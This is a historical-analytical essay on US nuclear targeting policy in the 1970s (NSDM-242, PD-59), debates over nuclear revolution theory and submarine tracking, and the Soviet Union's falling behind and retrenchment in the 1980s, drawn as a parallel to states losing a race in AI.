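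On 17 January 1974, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which directed the military to prepare limited nuclear options. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's memorandum to the president, *NSDM 242 -- Policy for Planning the Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the aim as ending a war on acceptable terms at the lowest feasible level of conflict. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, defended the policy publicly in his annual report that March. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* quotes him as wanting options "other than suicide or surrender".

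Amadae (2015) points out in *Deterrence* that the SIOP had contained most of the new plans' military targets since 1962. The new plans would spare some targets at first, including centres of Soviet political leadership, so that Soviet leaders would still have something to lose and a reason to stop. For an all-out war, planners also put more weight on preventing Soviet recovery. Guidance from April 1974, described in the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), called for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 per cent of the enemy's war-supporting economy. The aim of preventing recovery relied on the kind of comparison between two ruined countries that Jervis dismissed as apolitical.

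Carter came to office in 1977 hoping to reduce the arms race. In his first directive on strategy, PD-18, he settled for "essential equivalence" with the Soviet Union, rejecting both an inferior force and the ability to carry out a disarming first strike. But he and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, disliked the war plans they had inherited because most of the supposedly limited options would still have caused massive destruction.

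The review they ordered reported in November 1978 that the Soviets had a concept of victory even in nuclear war. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski argued that all-out war became more likely if it was the only nuclear war the United States could fight. He was pressing for more elaborate plans, but he agreed with the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that the threat to the Soviet population was the main thing deterring Soviet leaders. Harold Brown, by then defence secretary, disagreed.

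Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. He told the Pentagon to direct its first response to a Soviet nuclear attack mainly at military forces and command centres, and to keep a reserve of survivable weapons for later. New intelligence systems were to let commanders find a target, strike it and check the result before choosing another, a capability called "look-shoot-look". According to an official comparison in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy*, commanders under NSDM-242 needed communications mostly to transmit emergency orders and to talk to Moscow and other governments. PD-59 required much more of communications, because commanders would have to direct nuclear and conventional operations together through a prolonged conflict.

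William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, imagined that "days and weeks" might pass while each side searched for worthwhile targets. He thought leaders would realise how scarce their weapons were and not waste them on cities. In one exercise, Brown had used strategic weapons to chase enemy troops in Eastern Europe and Korea. The directive also included an option to launch missiles on warning of an attack, over the objections of White House staff who considered it very dangerous.

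Carter was less clearly trying to escape the stalemate. In *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, Carter (1980) wrote that an adversary should see that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory". He also wanted the United States to be capable of "fighting successfully", but defined success as denying the enemy its aims and making it suffer unacceptable losses. A government could want that and still believe that neither side could win. In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's book, Craig and Amadae (2021) nevertheless describe the policy as a plan to win. PD-18 renounced a disarming strike, which counts against their reading, although weapons aimed at Soviet missiles and leaders would have looked threatening in Moscow whatever the White House intended.

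Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, raised that problem in September 1980, warning that the reported emphasis on targeting leaders and command centres would make Moscow feel more vulnerable. Odom later complained that little of consequence was done to carry out the new doctrine. PD-59 is therefore better evidence of what the White House wanted than of what American forces could do.

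### Green's delicate balance

Green thinks these policies made sense because the stalemate was less secure than the theory's proponents assumed. Improvements in accuracy or submarine detection could make part of a force vulnerable, and officials could not be sure how far these improvements would go. Each side could also see itself as the defender, as in the dispute over Berlin.

He adds in Mahnken's roundtable that mistaken beliefs create another problem. In a crisis, one government may correctly believe that nobody can win a nuclear war, while the other wrongly believes that it has a military advantage. The first then has strong reasons to back down and the second has every reason to stand firm, so understanding the stalemate weakens a government's bargaining position. Each government therefore has an incentive to watch what its rival believes, and perhaps to act as though it might fight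 a nuclear war itself.

American officials worried that Soviet leaders might think their state could survive a nuclear war, and might therefore take more risks than American leaders would. Soviet civil defence included deep shelters for thousands of party officials. According to a 1975 intelligence estimate, Moscow probably expected its civil defence measures to preserve a political and economic elite.

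This explains why Washington might compete. To explain how, Green uses the idea of *comparative constitutional fitness*, which David D'Lugo and Ronald Rogowski developed in a study of the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. It means how well a country's political system can extract resources, direct them and turn them into weapons, compared with its rival's. American officials believed that a Soviet command economy could turn out missiles in large numbers without having to persuade a legislature, but they had more confidence in American technology. A race in quality combined with a treaty limiting quantity would therefore suit them better than an unrestricted race or a general freeze.

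In Green's view, competition could be worthwhile even if the United States never escaped the stalemate. A contributor to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* on the book sums this up as "nuclear competition pays." Competition might discourage challenges before they became crises, reassure allies, draw Soviet spending into areas where it was less efficient, and lead Moscow to adjust its diplomacy.

The theory fits some years better than others. Castillo has trouble reconciling it with Robert McNamara's later years at the Pentagon in the 1960s, when the United States almost seemed to pause in the race. Green points out that McNamara continued to develop MIRVs and more accurate missiles, but concedes he can only partly explain the policy. Scholars also disagree about why Carter changed course. According to Amadae, the political scientist Brian Auten thinks Carter's team learned from the strategic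 facts it faced. Amadae herself thinks the team absorbed Schlesinger's doctrine.

A rational response to a false belief does not show that the danger was real, so it matters whether American officials were right about Moscow. Craig and Amadae stress that the shift towards PD-59 did not follow any new Soviet weapon, and note that Green himself attributes it to new American interpretations of Soviet doctrine and civil defence. Those interpretations were probably wrong. Post-Cold War research summarised by the National Security Archive suggests that Soviet military leaders thought neither side could win, had no working definition of victory, and had little confidence that their country would survive. Shulman warned at the time against giving Soviet military writings too much weight, because Soviet readers could easily have drawn the same alarming conclusions about the United States from American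 military writings.

Soviet weapons modernisation in the 1970s caused similar alarm. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which the Soviets might destroy American land-based missiles, and this fear contributed to the large American build-up that began late in the decade. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) argues that the window did not exist.

Castillo recalls that at a public debate, Donald Rumsfeld asked supporters of the theory what would happen if they were wrong about mutual assured destruction (MAD). Such a mistake would certainly have done serious harm, but the same question applies to the policy Rumsfeld preferred, because plans to strike an enemy's missiles and leaders can make that enemy quicker to launch.

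### What submarine tracking could achieve

The most direct challenge to the idea that the stalemate was secure comes from the tracking of submarines, which are supposed to be the safest part of a nuclear force. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) found that the United States had developed substantial capabilities to track Soviet missile submarines and mobile land-based missiles, and concluded that second-strike forces had been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed.

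The Navy combined several kinds of intelligence to find Soviet submarines. A network of seabed microphones called SOSUS detected submarines over long distances, and the Navy used it to direct patrol aircraft and attack submarines towards them. Ships towed further arrays of microphones, and listening stations intercepted Soviet radio signals. An attack submarine could then fall in behind its target and stay there. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* describes how USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet missile submarine of the type NATO called Yankee in 1978, as far as anyone knows without the Soviet crew noticing. *Batfish* travelled 10,369 miles to follow the other boat for 8,871, and returned to port after 77 days under water.

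Trailing was easier because the Soviet Navy kept few submarines on patrol at once. Through the mid-1970s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, it usually had only about three Yankees on patrol in the Atlantic and one in the Pacific.

Yet disarming the Soviet Union would have required far more than trailing four submarines. If the Navy had had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one before it fired, its chance of destroying all four would have been 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Each Yankee carried 16 missiles, so there would have been roughly a one-in-three chance that at least 16 missiles remained. The Navy would also have had to attack all four submarines at almost the same moment, while other American forces destroyed more than a thousand land-based missiles before anyone in Moscow ordered a launch.

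The rest of the Soviet submarines were in port, where they were easy to find, and an American surprise attack might have destroyed most of them. But the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* explains that the Soviets kept many of them ready to go to sea in a crisis, and that submarines with longer-range missiles could hit the United States from their bases or after a short voyage. A surprise attack would therefore have been more likely to succeed on an ordinary day, when neither government had much reason to start a war, than during a crisis.

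In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises the research but expects sceptics to object to how often Long and Green describe capabilities with words such as "likely" and "could have". A record of successful patrols is good evidence that the Navy could find submarines but weaker evidence that the United States could have destroyed them all. Long and Green caution readers against drawing stronger conclusions than they do. In Mahnken's roundtable, Green says he does not think the United States ever escaped the stalemate, though he thinks it came close.

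American tracking of Soviet submarines may even have made some kinds of accident less likely. Sagan argues in the same roundtable that it pushed the submarines back towards their own coasts. Missiles launched from there would have taken longer to arrive, giving American bombers and command aircraft more time to take off. Green accepts that competition can have such effects, but points out that the Soviet Yankee-class submarines never stopped patrolling near the United States.

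### The wider case against the theory

Lieber and Press offer a more general explanation of why nuclear powers keep competing, as the United States did in the 1970s. They begin with how long it takes to reach a stalemate. Craig and Amadae report that, in Lieber and Press's chronology, Moscow had no assured ability to retaliate until about 1962, and mutual assured destruction began only in 1965.

Until then, a small arsenal could be a liability. As Avey explains their reasoning, even a vulnerable Soviet force made an American attack less likely in peacetime, because some weapons might get through. But once a war had started, the United States would have had a strong incentive to destroy that force immediately, so having it would have made the war much worse for the Soviet Union. Lieber and Press therefore want a force that no conceivable disarming strike could destroy, whereas Waltz was content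 to leave the attacker in doubt.

They also argue that technology can reverse a stalemate, citing much of the same late Cold War evidence as Green. They add that recent advances in sensors and computing are eroding the stalemate further. If they are right, falling behind in technology can endanger the retaliatory force itself.

Finally, Lieber and Press doubt that nuclear weapons reliably deter conventional attack. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. A nuclear-armed state that is losing a conventional war may threaten or carry out limited nuclear strikes to make the enemy stop. If it expects to rely on such strikes, it needs more than the ability to destroy cities, and its rival needs some way to counter them.

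Craig and Amadae reply that these wars do not test the theory, because it concerns major war between nuclear powers and none of the attackers had nuclear weapons at the time. The reply is sound, but a state with weak conventional forces may worry just as much about attacks by non-nuclear neighbours. Second-strike forces may prevent the conquest of such a state but not deter every attack on it.

Gavin and Bell add reasons for competition that have little to do with the homeland's survival. Avey quotes Gavin's view that few allies would have trusted American protection if Washington had accepted parity with Moscow. Those allies might then have built their own nuclear weapons. American leaders wanted to prevent this because nuclear deterrence would have limited America's freedom of action. Bell argues that nuclear weapons make it easier for states to pursue the goals they already have. What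 a state does with them depends on the threats it faces, its alliances and whether its power is rising or declining.

In the 1970s, these concerns all applied to Western Europe. Early in Carter's presidency, American officials concluded that the Soviet SS-20, a new missile aimed mainly at Europe, required no special response, because NATO had other nuclear forces to counter it. According to Castillo, the allies, especially West Germany, persuaded them otherwise. He suspects that the United States would still have raced without its nuclear guarantee to Europe, but much less intensely.

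### Who wanted the race?

Many defenders of the theory blame domestic politics. They argue that presidents understood the stalemate, but that the military services wanted bigger budgets and offensive missions and found allies in Congress and industry who also wanted new weapons.

Sagan's evidence for the military's influence includes its handling of NSDM-242, which was supposed to let a president spare Soviet cities during a limited war. In the 1980s, two officials discovered that the planners had defined a "city" so oddly that a strike ordered under this restriction would have destroyed the cities anyway. The planners had told neither the White House nor the defence secretary's staff. The military had kept control of what would actually happen, whatever Nixon, Ford and Carter had signed.

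But military resistance to civilian orders did not always intensify the competition. Green responds in Mahnken's roundtable that the generals were attached to a single, enormous war plan, which was close to what a believer in MAD would expect. Civilians wanted limited options and plans for a long war, and the military delayed them. When Carter's advisers produced still more elaborate plans, the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that they lacked the forces to carry out what the historian Janne Nolan calls "civilian fantasies".

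The origins of PD-59 support Green. A small group of civilians and White House staff pushed the directive through. Odom wanted to abolish the SIOP but kept a section on pre-planned attacks, partly to avoid shocking the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Brzezinski excluded the State Department from the drafting, and Edmund Muskie, Vance's successor as secretary of state, learned of the directive from the newspapers.

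The influence of industry is harder to rule out. Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks Green neglected the companies that made missiles and bombers and profited from fears about the balance. Green says he looked for signs that these companies had shaped the preferences of the executive branch and Congress and found little, but he allows that other archives might contain more.

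Craig and Amadae argue that Lieber and Press cannot infer a sound strategic reason from the fact that a policy lasted. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and treated the survival of South Vietnam as a vital interest for about twenty. Officials defended both policies as strategically necessary, then abandoned them. Craig and Amadae do not claim to have shown that domestic interests caused the arms race, which they consider very difficult to prove.

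They also distinguish military planners from political leaders. The American military prepared to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but when war seemed possible over Berlin and Cuba, political leaders made major concessions despite the country's large nuclear advantage. After 1962, both superpowers avoided direct showdowns. This resembles Jervis's defence that leaders handled crises as though they believed in the stalemate, whatever weapons they bought.

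Other defenders argue instead that the theory was advice, and that governments were wrong to ignore it. Green replies that such advice still implies something about behaviour, because if there is no rational alternative to following it, governments that depart from it must have some irrational motive. He thinks he has found a rational alternative and documents showing that officials acted on it. He has a good case against anyone who attributes the whole competition to bureaucratic pressure. But officials can reason carefully and still misjudge a rival's intentions or the risks of their own policy, so the advice might have been right even if those who rejected it were rational.

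Avey thinks the critics' concession that major war between nuclear powers is unlikely is in tension with the rest of their case. If technology can undo a stalemate and governments disagree about who is defending what, war should be a serious possibility. He suggests that fear of losing control still restrains leaders, and that the uncertainty Green describes may even strengthen that fear. Green observes that other factors could also explain the long peace, such as the simplicity of a world with only two great powers.

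### Two cities or twenty

Suppose American counterforce could have reduced the number of cities destroyed by Soviet retaliation from twenty to two. Proponents of damage limitation would call that an enormous gain, because tens of millions more people might survive. Jervis and Glaser would reply that no president would start a war over Berlin or the Persian Gulf if it meant losing even two cities. Both sides may be right, because saving lives after deterrence has failed is a different aim from winning concessions beforehand.

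The bargaining question depends on how leaders value partial destruction. In the earlier example, a challenger who valued the stake at 100 faced a defender who would accept a nuclear risk of up to 23 per cent. If the loss of twenty cities counts as 1,000, the same formula, *v*/(*v* + *D*), gives the highest risk the challenger would accept for different expected losses.

| What the challenger expects in a nuclear war | Loss (*D*) | Highest risk the challenger will accept |
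|---|---|---|
| Twenty cities destroyed | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two destroyed, if every city counts equally | 100 | 50% |
| Two destroyed, if the first losses count for most | 900 | 10% |
| An 80% chance of two and a 20% chance of twenty, if every city counts equally | 280 | 26% |

The ability to limit damage overturns the defender's advantage if every city counts equally, but changes almost nothing if losing one city is nearly as bad as losing twenty. Even if every city counts equally, uncertainty reduces the benefit. In the last row, a one-in-five chance that the strike fails lowers the challenger's limit from 50 per cent to 26, barely above the defender's.

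Castillo comes close to the view that the first losses matter most. Green's evidence persuaded him, somewhat uneasily, that the United States might have avoided assured destruction in the late Cold War. He thinks it would still have faced what he calls *mutually assured retaliation*, in which each side can limit the damage it suffers, but the damage is still terrible. Even studies of limited nuclear attacks estimated tens of millions of casualties on each side, so he doubts that the United States would have gained much bargaining power. A country's size also matters. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom. A British government would therefore have needed almost perfect protection to feel any safer.

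A partial ability to limit damage also brings a new danger. If a first strike could save some cities, both sides have a reason to launch early in a crisis that they would otherwise lack. The side with the more vulnerable weapons may fear losing them, and the other side knows this. Green thinks the bargaining benefits are inseparable from this danger, because an opponent has reason to back down only if it believes the stronger side might strike. He does not think anyone can know in advance how much superiority would be enough.

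No evidence from the 1970s settles how presidents would have valued those losses. Paul Nitze, who served in government under presidents of both parties, believed that superior forces would deter better than a threat to cities, and he thought carrying out that threat would be suicidal. Brzezinski and Vance thought the threat to the population was what deterred Moscow. The documents show that powerful officials wanted to limit damage, but they don't show that any of them would have risked two American cities to win a dispute.

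### What Washington stood to lose

The competition of the 1970s refutes the prediction that two governments will stop seeking advantage once both have large second-strike forces. It is also hard to dismiss the competition as the work of generals and contractors, because leaders valued an advantage enough to pay for it, and some of their reasons were strategic. But this does not show that the United States would have lost its security by falling behind.

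Much of what American officials hoped to gain concerned other countries. In the roundtable, Green links the demand for superiority to the American strategy of defending allies close to a rival's territory. A rival will often care more about its own region than the United States does, so the United States seeks military strength to make up for its weaker resolve. He concludes that Americans who want to avoid a new nuclear arms race should probably consider giving up some commitments. This suggests that if the United States had settled for a secure retaliatory force, it could still have protected itself but might have had more trouble persuading West Germany or Japan that it would protect them.

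The 1970s do not cleanly test whether secure nuclear forces make falling behind tolerable, because the United States never stopped competing. In 1972 it accepted about 640 fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, and the Soviets took no NATO territory as a result. But the United States was ahead in MIRVs and submarine tracking, so it had not fallen behind in everything that mattered. No one can know how the Soviets would have behaved if the United States had settled for a smaller and less accurate force.

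The period after the Cold War provides some indirect evidence. Craig and Amadae observe that the United States then had a greater lead than any earlier state in modern history. Russia was in steep decline and China was still a modest military power. Yet both kept nuclear forces that could retaliate, and Craig and Amadae argue that this made it too dangerous for the United States to invade either country or even to coerce it seriously.

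## The Soviet Union in the 1980s: falling behind and pulling back

Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union actually fell behind. By the early 1980s its economy had almost stopped growing, and it was losing ground in electronics and computing just as both were becoming central to modern weapons. Because it fell behind while holding thousands of nuclear warheads, it is the closest historical parallel to a nuclear-armed state losing a race in AI. Its leaders spent several years trying to keep up, then gave up much of what they had been competing for.

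### The size of the gap

Soviet growth was rapid in the 1950s, slowed after 1960 and fell sharply in the mid-1970s. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) cites a CIA estimate that the Soviet economy peaked at 57 per cent of American output in 1970. Critics, including some of the CIA's own economists, think that figure is much too high. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. At growth rates of 2 and 3 per cent a year, an economy that starts at half its rival's size falls to about 45 per cent in ten years. A slightly smaller difference in growth between Britain and Germany alarmed British politicians and industrialists before the First World War.

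The gap in computing was far wider. In 1987 Soviet factories produced 51,000 personal computers and American factories 8,668,000, or 170 times as many. Gorbachev later wrote that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the Soviet Union spent on science went to military research and development. Meanwhile, Western and Japanese companies were sharing the cost of new technology through cross-border alliances, especially in microelectronics, computers and aerospace. Soviet engineers had no part in these alliances, and Brooks and Wohlforth think this isolation made an old technological lag much harder to close.

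The CIA estimated that defence took 15 per cent of Soviet output in 1980. The economist Clifford Gaddy, working from the share of the workforce employed in the defence sector, put the figure for the early 1980s at 20 per cent. Defence took roughly 40 per cent of the state budget. Foreign aid cost perhaps another 2 per cent of output, and the Soviet Union also subsidised its Eastern European allies by sending them energy and raw materials in return for goods that few buyers outside the bloc wanted.

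The nuclear force was in better condition, though Soviet leaders worried about it too. *Negotiating Primacy* reports that about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, less than half the number American analysts thought possible. Even with one warhead each, 300 missiles could have done catastrophic damage. But about three-quarters of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, and the United States was developing more accurate weapons to attack them. Soviet leaders were not confident of keeping their second-strike capability, and they feared that Washington wanted to be able to win a nuclear war or force them to submit in a crisis.

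### Ogarkov and the microelectronics alarm

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, gave the best-known warning about the new technology. He expected that precision weapons linked by computers to fast target-finding sensors would make conventional forces almost as effective as nuclear ones. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, he also said that neither superpower could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a single strike and escape crushing retaliation.

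Ogarkov accepted the nuclear stalemate but was still alarmed. If neither side could use its nuclear weapons, conventional weapons might decide a war in Europe, and the best ones would depend on electronics that Soviet industry could not make. By Jervis's reasoning, the risk of escalation should have kept NATO from exploiting such an advantage, but Soviet officers were unwilling to rely on that.

Many Soviet officials still trusted their existing weapons but feared the next generation of American ones. General M. A. Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, recalled a plan to merge research institutes and put the best scientists to work on microelectronics, much as the country had once concentrated its resources on nuclear weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the Soviet Union made that earlier effort in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fastest. By the 1980s the economy was stagnant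 and could not easily pay for another such effort.

### The response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called Star Wars. It was meant to develop defences, many of them based in space, against ballistic missiles. Even a defence too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might stop the missiles that survived an American first strike. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to take away his country's ability to retaliate.

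Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soviet scientists were sceptical of SDI early on. An official commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither country was likely to deploy even prototypes of laser and other directed-energy weapons before about 2000. But the defence industry saw a chance to get money for its own projects, and in July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. Both programmes were meant to have the technology ready by 1995, in case the government decided to build a full missile defence.

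The most ambitious project was Skif, a laser weapon that would attack satellites from orbit. The laser was not ready, so the industry hurried to launch a mock-up. By early 1987 the planned launch had become a diplomatic embarrassment, because Gorbachev was trying to persuade Reagan not to test weapons in space. Officials cancelled most of the mock-up's experiments. The mock-up failed to reach orbit that May because of a software error, and work on its successor stopped within months.

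By then the government had become more interested in defeating an American defence than in copying it. In October 1986, two days after the Reagan–Gorbachev summit at Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures. Engineers suggested missiles that would burn their fuel faster, leaving less time for an attack during launch, or spin to spread the heat from a laser. They also worked on better decoys and manoeuvrable warheads. Soviet planners estimated that one package of anti-satellite projects would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000.

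Countermeasures can be cheap because a defence has to be almost perfect. Suppose 300 warheads survive a first strike and the attacker's defence stops 90 per cent of them, so 30 arrive. If decoys reduce the defence's success rate to 80 per cent, 60 arrive, twice as many as before.

Little of what the Soviet Union planned ever entered service.

| Project | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defend Moscow against missiles | Interceptor deployment ran from 1990 to 1992 |
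| Skif | Attack satellites with a laser in orbit | The mock-up failed in May 1987 and work soon stopped |
| IS-MU | Attack satellites with interceptors launched from the ground | Entered service in April 1991 and left it in 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Attack satellites with interceptors on silo-based missiles | One test of the interceptor, in November 1990 |
| Albatros | Glide a warhead past missile defences | Two flight tests in 1990 |
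| Modular missiles | Confuse defences by splitting into several rockets early in flight | Never went beyond studies |

Podvig finds no sign that responding to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) measurably strained the Soviet economy. This conflicts with a popular account of the end of the Cold War, in which SDI drew the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. The most expensive projects, including the Moscow missile defence and a heavy space launcher, predated SDI, and most of the others never got beyond the planning stage. Because Soviet cost figures are unreliable, he bases this judgement mainly on what the country tested and deployed.

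His documents suggest that SDI mattered in another way. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan would not limit SDI. In December 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles without any limit on SDI. Podvig thinks that plans for affordable countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to sign. If so, they stopped trying to match an American technology once they believed they could retaliate without it. This is good evidence for nuclear revolution theory, although they took more than four years to reach that point and spent part of that time funding an imitation of SDI.

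### Gorbachev's retreat

At first, Gorbachev planned higher military spending for 1986–90, escalated the war in Afghanistan to try to win it, and agreed to send more arms to Soviet clients. He hoped that reform would speed up economic growth enough to pay for all this. But in October 1986 he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race, "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities."

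Earlier that year he had called for limiting military power to *reasonable sufficiency*, enough for defence without trying to match every possible enemy. The idea resembled Jervis's and Waltz's advice, but it did not specify how much was enough, and at first it changed little. Growth fell from 4.1 per cent in 1986, a year with a good harvest, to 1.3 per cent in 1987. The budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The Politburo then considered publishing the true cost of defence to win support for the cuts. Gorbachev refused, because people who knew the cost would have thought the cuts absurdly small.

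Gorbachev also gave up a good deal in the negotiations that led to the START I treaty of 1991. The Soviet Union agreed to halve its force of heavy SS-18 missiles, from 308 to 154, and in 1989 it stopped making limits on space weapons a condition of the treaty. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that the treaty's counting rules would let the United States deploy at least 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. But Soviet negotiators rejected an American proposal to ban mobile land-based missiles, which American officials privately admitted they could not target effectively. Gorbachev was willing to accept a smaller force than the American one as he kept the land-based weapons most likely to survive an attack.

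Giving up control of Eastern Europe was a much larger concession. Communist governments fell across the region in 1989, and Soviet troops did not intervene to save them. Germany reunified inside NATO in 1990, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, dissolved in July 1991. Gorbachev had not planned this outcome, and until 1989 he and his advisers hoped that both alliances would break up and leave the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers in a less divided world.

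### Nuclear weapons as a margin of safety

Germany had invaded the Soviet Union through Eastern Europe in 1941, and Soviet governments had treated the region as a buffer ever since. Waltz claims that nuclear deterrence makes buffers unnecessary, which may be one reason Gorbachev could give up the region. Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), in *Pushing and pulling*, argue that nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from the fear of territorial aggression while making its own expansion too dangerous. They add that the shared danger of nuclear war gave both superpowers strong reasons to cooperate. Kenneth Oye, whom Green quotes, claims that a "relatively peaceful nuclearized environment" also encouraged liberalisation inside the Soviet Union and its bloc.

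Brooks and Wohlforth make a weaker claim, that nuclear weapons provided a "margin of safety" that made it easier for many in Moscow to accept retrenchment, or pulling back from foreign commitments. But they say nuclear weapons did not create the new interest in retrenchment, because nothing important about those weapons changed in the period. Green cites them among scholars who regard mutual assured destruction as fundamental to the Soviet shift, which is a stronger claim than they make.

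The weaker claim is more convincing. The Soviet Union already had a large retaliatory force when it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, so having that force cannot explain why it withdrew ten years later. Soviet leaders needed some other reason to retreat, and nuclear weapons could then make the retreat less frightening.

Even this is hard to prove, since declining states have sometimes pulled back without nuclear weapons. Britain did so before the First World War and sought better relations with Germany, its fastest-growing rival. Unlike the Soviet Union, however, Britain was not giving up the route by which an enemy had recently invaded it. Soviet leaders' insistence on mobile missiles and the confidence they drew from countermeasures are more direct evidence that they cared about keeping their deterrent as they gave up other things. Neither proves that they would have kept troops in East Germany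 without that deterrent. The officials whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote on the need to retreat talk mostly about money and technology.

### Decline, ideas and politics

Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the Soviet pullback mainly to economic decline. They reason that if new ideas had been decisive, officials who rejected those ideas should have fought hard against Gorbachev's foreign policy. Many conservatives in the party, the army and the defence industry disliked particular concessions, but their opposition to the general course was late and ineffective. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, later defence minister, recalled agreeing in 1985 that "there was nothing left for investment in the economy" and that defence spending might have to fall.

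Soviet reluctance to use force also predated Gorbachev. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81, when the independent trade union Solidarity challenged the communist government, a Politburo commission unanimously ruled out sending Soviet troops. Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted". Wohlforth therefore finds it unsurprising that Gorbachev avoided force in 1989, when the country had even less money.

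But Soviet leaders could have responded to decline in more than one way. Gorbachev tried a more competitive policy first, and another leader might have persisted with it longer. Jack Snyder (1988) noted that Yegor Ligachev, the second-ranking member of the Politburo, had doubts about the pace of reform and held views on détente closer to Brezhnev's. If Gorbachev's programme had run into trouble, Ligachev might have replaced it with a more limited one. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that conservatives such as Ligachev also favoured cutting the costs of empire. That makes some retreat likely under either man, but it does not show that Ligachev would have given up East Germany.

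Ideas may have mattered most in determining how far the retreat went. *The end of the Cold War after 20 years* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2011), which introduces a collection of essays, presents Thomas Risse and Robert English as defenders of this view. Both trace much of Gorbachev's thinking to Western ideas about arms control and cooperation. Another contributor, Henry Nau, emphasises pressure from Reagan's military build-up and Reagan's confidence in the Western model. Deudney and Ikenberry doubt that the build-up did much to change the real balance of power, but think it taught both leaders how dangerous the rivalry was. They report that scholars were no closer to a consensus after twenty years. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that ending the conflict took both personal will and favourable circumstances.

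Nuclear weapons were among the circumstances of the Soviet retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth deliberately counted only the economic costs of the old policy, so their study does not show how much the deterrent contributed. Their evidence does make it difficult to argue that Soviet leaders retreated mainly because they felt safe. The leaders retreated because they could not afford to continue, and feeling safe from invasion probably made some of them more willing to admit it.

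### What the arsenal could not protect

No foreign army invaded the Soviet Union as it declined. This fits the claim that a state with a secure second-strike capability can fall behind without risking conquest, but it is weak evidence, because there may have been no attack to deter. Deudney and Ikenberry themselves count the growing number of non-aggressive states around the Soviet Union as a separate source of its security.

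The United States and its allies still gained a great deal without threatening war. They had capital and technology that Moscow wanted, and they restricted what their companies could sell to it. The Soviet nuclear arsenal could deter an invasion, but it could not make foreign companies build factories or share their designs. Soviet officials understood that better access required a milder foreign policy. In December 1987, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that the Soviet Union was in trouble and could not remain isolated, and gave this as the reason for accepting a lopsided treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

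In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. Its technological lag was only one cause. In *The Decline Of Soviet Power*, Katz quotes Gorbachev's warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state". The economist Anders Åslund, another contributor to Deudney and Ikenberry's collection, blames the inherent limits of state socialism and argues that Gorbachev's badly designed reforms turned chronic weakness into a crisis. Output fell by about 12 per cent in 1990. Nuclear weapons were useless against republics that wanted to leave, because the government would have been threatening its own territory.

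Falling behind the West contributed to the collapse in at least two ways. Decades of military competition consumed resources that the civilian economy needed. And as Soviet citizens and officials learned more about Western living standards, they lost faith in a system that had promised to overtake capitalism. A secure arsenal could have eased the first problem, because a government that trusted its deterrent could have cut its conventional forces much earlier. But if Åslund is right about the economy's limits, the savings probably would not have rescued it. The arsenal could not ease the second problem, because the comparison with Western living standards would have been damaging even without military competition.

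Whether the outcome was tolerable depends on what Soviet leaders wanted to preserve. If they mainly wanted to protect the lives of the population, the Soviet Union fared far better than the states that lost the Second World War. They did lose their sphere of influence, though many of them had already concluded that it cost too much. They also lost the Communist Party's rule and the union itself. Most great powers that fall behind do not dissolve, but the Soviet Union was unusually vulnerable to this because it had a multinational population and a government that had staked its legitimacy on outperforming its rival.

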